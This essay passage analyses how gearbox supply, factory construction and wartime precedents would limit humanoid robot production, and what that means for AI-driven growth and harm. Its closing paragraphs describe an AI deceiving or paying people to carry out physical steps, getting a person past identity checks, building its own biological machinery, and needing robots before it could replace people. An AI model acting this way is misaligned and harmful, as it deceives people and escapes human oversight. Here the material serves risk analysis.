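Even perfect control software would be of limited use without robots to run it on. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research and marketing. Production of humanoids had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. Factories also made about 570,000 robot arms, and production of those was doubling every eight years.

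Gearboxes are the tightest limit on humanoid production. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each major joint needs a precise gearbox to convert speed into force. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has six gearboxes of one kind and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first kind and 2 million of the second each year, so either kind would limit production to about 500,000 robots a year, even if no other industry used any. Robots with very dexterous hands might need at least three times as many gearboxes.

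Building new factories also takes time. A robot factory might take six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries, although converting a car factory can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. That is a modest amount of construction for the world economy, so time would be a bigger problem than money.

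Wartime manufacturing suggests how much an emergency could speed up production. During the Second World War, American fighter-plane production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year. But the United States still took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They think making more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

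Ten million robots working around the clock could replace roughly 40 million people on 40-hour weeks, if the robots were as fast as people and never broke down. Billions of people do physical work, so even at ten million robots a year, replacing them all would take decades unless production kept growing.

Binder is more optimistic and expects tens of millions of robots a year within a few years of AGI. His estimate is higher partly because he includes robots of every shape and assumes AI can do the work of engineers and managers. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots. They agree that such robots would eventually speed up production, but only once there are many of them.

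Companies would have a strong incentive to replace workers with robots. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it did useful work day and night, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. If it replaced one person on a 40-hour week, it would take 25 weeks, before counting electricity and repairs. Either way, investors would buy as many robots as factories could make, so the supply of gearboxes matters more than the price of a robot.

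### Intelligence, output and harm

Physical limits would delay growth in intelligence the least. AI research needs chips and electricity, but better algorithms can get more out of existing chips. The delay would be longer in subjects that depend on new facts about the world. An AI that was a better scientist might need fewer medical trials, or learn more from old ones, but it would still have to wait five years to find out how patients are doing five years after a treatment. So an AI could be far ahead of people in mathematics and programming while progress in medicine still depended on slow experiments.

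Growth in output would take years, even on Binder's optimistic assumptions, because someone has to build the first robots and power stations. The delay matters for anyone who expects AI to end poverty soon after it becomes superintelligent. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production.

AI may be able to cause harm before robots are widespread. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress in a few years, and lists new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the dangers. A cyberattack needs no robots. A new weapon needs materials and probably some testing, but a single working weapon can do enormous damage, while a single working robot adds almost nothing to the economy. An AI could also pay or deceive people into doing the physical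 steps, as Ma and Narayanan's imagined agent relied on a person to get past identity checks.

Yudkowsky goes further, suggesting that an AI able to design proteins could build its own biological machinery and stop depending on the human economy. If so, the shortage of gearboxes would not stop it. But he assumes that the designs would work without lengthy laboratory testing. AI might predict well how a single protein behaves and still need many slow experiments to make thousands of them work together, so physical limits could delay this kind of harm the most.

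Some other kinds of harm do depend on output. Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead would have four times the production of its rival, and could use it to make weapons. Rivals and citizens would have years to see the factories being built.

An AI that wanted to replace people altogether would also need robots to maintain its chips and power stations. Until it had enough robots, it would have a reason to keep people alive and the economy running. That would offer little protection against an AI that doesn't care about its own survival, or against a person who uses an AI as a weapon.
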